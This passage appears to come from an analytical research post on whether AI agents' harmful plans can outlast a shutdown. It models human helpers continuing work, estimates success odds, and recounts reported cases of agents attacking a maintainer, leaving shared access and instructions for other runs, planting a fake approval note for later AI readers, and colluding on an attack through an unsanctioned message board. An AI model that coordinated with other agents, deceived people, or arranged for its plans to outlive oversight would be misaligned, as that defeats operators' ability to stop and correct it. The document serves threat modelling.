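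Anthropic called this "momentum" and thought the model was taking its own progress notes as evidence that its approach had already been validated. The replays didn't involve a two-day wait for an answer, but they still give reason to doubt that an agent would reconsider its plan afresh after a long wait, since it would read the same notes when it resumed.

AISI's follow-up study found less effect from early warnings, and even 16 clarifications did not deter Mythos 5. But AISI added them after the agent had chosen its target and done much of the preparation. That timing and the wording of the warnings may each explain part of the difference.

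### Helpers who keep working

In the worked example, five people have accepted by hour 15.5. The run ends at hour 34.5, but the helpers keep working until hour 63.5. A courier who has a parcel and an address will probably deliver it even if the software that placed the order is no longer running, and a worker with clear instructions and a fee in escrow will probably finish the job too.

The agent therefore has to keep running only until nobody needs anything more from it. If the helpers have complete instructions and somebody has arranged their pay, the agent could stop at hour 15.5 and the plan might still succeed. But if they need a question answered at hour 50, it has to be running then.

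There is little direct evidence about whether people keep helping after an AI's run ends. Nobody in the published accounts of AISI's test agreed to help, so nobody could carry on afterwards. The best examples come from the AI Village. Larissa Schiavo spent most of the 29 hours before the celebration waiting for agents that were offline, but she still turned up at the park. The volunteer in Philadelphia cleaned a park without any agent asking. But both knew that the project was harmless and run by AIs, and the agents came back the next day.

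Without the agent, some helpers will get stuck. If each of the five has an 80% chance of finishing the job without further guidance, the chance that all five finish is about 33%. If this is independent of whether anyone reports the plan, the chance that all five finish with no report by hour 63.5 is 0.33 × 0.39, or about 13%. A plan that depends on a single courier is much more likely to work, since one person with a simple job has fewer questions.

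How helpers respond when the agent goes silent also depends on what they believe about the work. Those who know it is criminal may suspect that the police are involved and walk away. Helpers who think the job is ordinary may just assume that the client is busy, and they could be harder to stop because they see nothing wrong with finishing.

An operator who shuts down an agent therefore also has to deal with the effects of what it has already done. After AISI stopped its runs, it had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. In the worked example, the operator would have to find the five helpers and the 45 other people who got the request, because someone who ignored the email at first could still agree to help days later.

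### What the AISI agents passed on

A plan could also outlast one run if another run continued the work. This happened to some extent in AISI's July tests. One Mythos 5 agent, separate from the one that targeted the maintainer, publicly shared access to an account it had created and left files, messages and written instructions. The Hacker News reports that agents in three other runs found the access and used it. One of them was built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Chaos Labs adds that agents used a shared project as a message board. At least four of the 122 runs were involved.

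Reports differ on why the agent left the access there. iTnews says it did so deliberately, to let other agents on the same test find and reuse it. The Hacker News also calls the leak deliberate, but says the agent was using GitHub to control its own software. When other agents turned up, it reportedly wrote them rules instead of changing the access. AISI says one agent offered to collaborate with others and gave instructions for reusing what it had left behind. By that point it was clearly sharing on purpose, but it may not have planned to from the start.

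This is hard to describe as one agent's plan. AISI had asked all the agents to solve the same kind of challenge, so they had a common aim before any of them left a message. They shared mostly a way to achieve it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used the account for an attack of its own. No published report describes a run taking over another run's unfinished dealings with a person, such as an unanswered email to a maintainer. Some of the runs also overlapped, so this was partly cooperation between agents working at the same time.

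AISI's follow-up study shows more directly that a new run can continue an old plan. According to Infobae, in almost all of the study's runs, a fresh instance of Mythos 5 went on to attack, relying on a written summary of the earlier work. But the researchers presented the summary as the model's own record, and an agent that finds a stranger's instructions on a public website has less reason to trust them.

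Such notes can also be false. Willison describes a diagram in AISI's technical report that mentions a fake message, left "for the next AI agent to read", saying the malicious change had been approved. The intended reader may well have been a developer's coding assistant rather than another run. But a later run that believed the message would have thought the maintainer had already agreed, and might have stopped trying to persuade him.

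The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, also in July 2026, is a better example of a shared plan. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had used an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to Redwood Research, one agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours of its first message.

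Some of these agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. That goes well beyond borrowing an account. The plan belonged to the group, so it could continue if any one agent stopped. However, the attack was a break-in that didn't have to wait for anyone's agreement, so it is weak evidence about whether agents could hand over a plan that depends on people.

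A human helper is probably harder to hand over from one run to the next than an account. The agent in the next run needs to know who agreed to help, what the previous agent told them and what it promised to pay. If the helper has to explain all this, they may start to wonder who is in charge. Good notes would solve much of the problem, as they do when one employee takes over a client from another.

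If handovers work, they help most when a plan only just misses its deadline. Two runs of 34.5 hours, with one handover, would cover the 63.5 hours in the worked example. Asking people one at a time and then doing the work would take 648 hours, or 19 runs with 18 handovers. If each handover had a 90% chance of success, the chance that all 18 would succeed would be about 15%.

Even 90% may be too high outside a test. AISI's agents all worked on the same challenge during the same four days, with open access to the same internet. The next run of a commercial model will usually have a different user and task, and no obvious reason to look for an earlier run's notes or act on them. A handover would be much easier if an operator restarted an agent on the same task with its old files.

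Agents that share an account can also all lose it at once. GitHub suspended the account that the AISI agents had shared, which cut off every run that relied on it.
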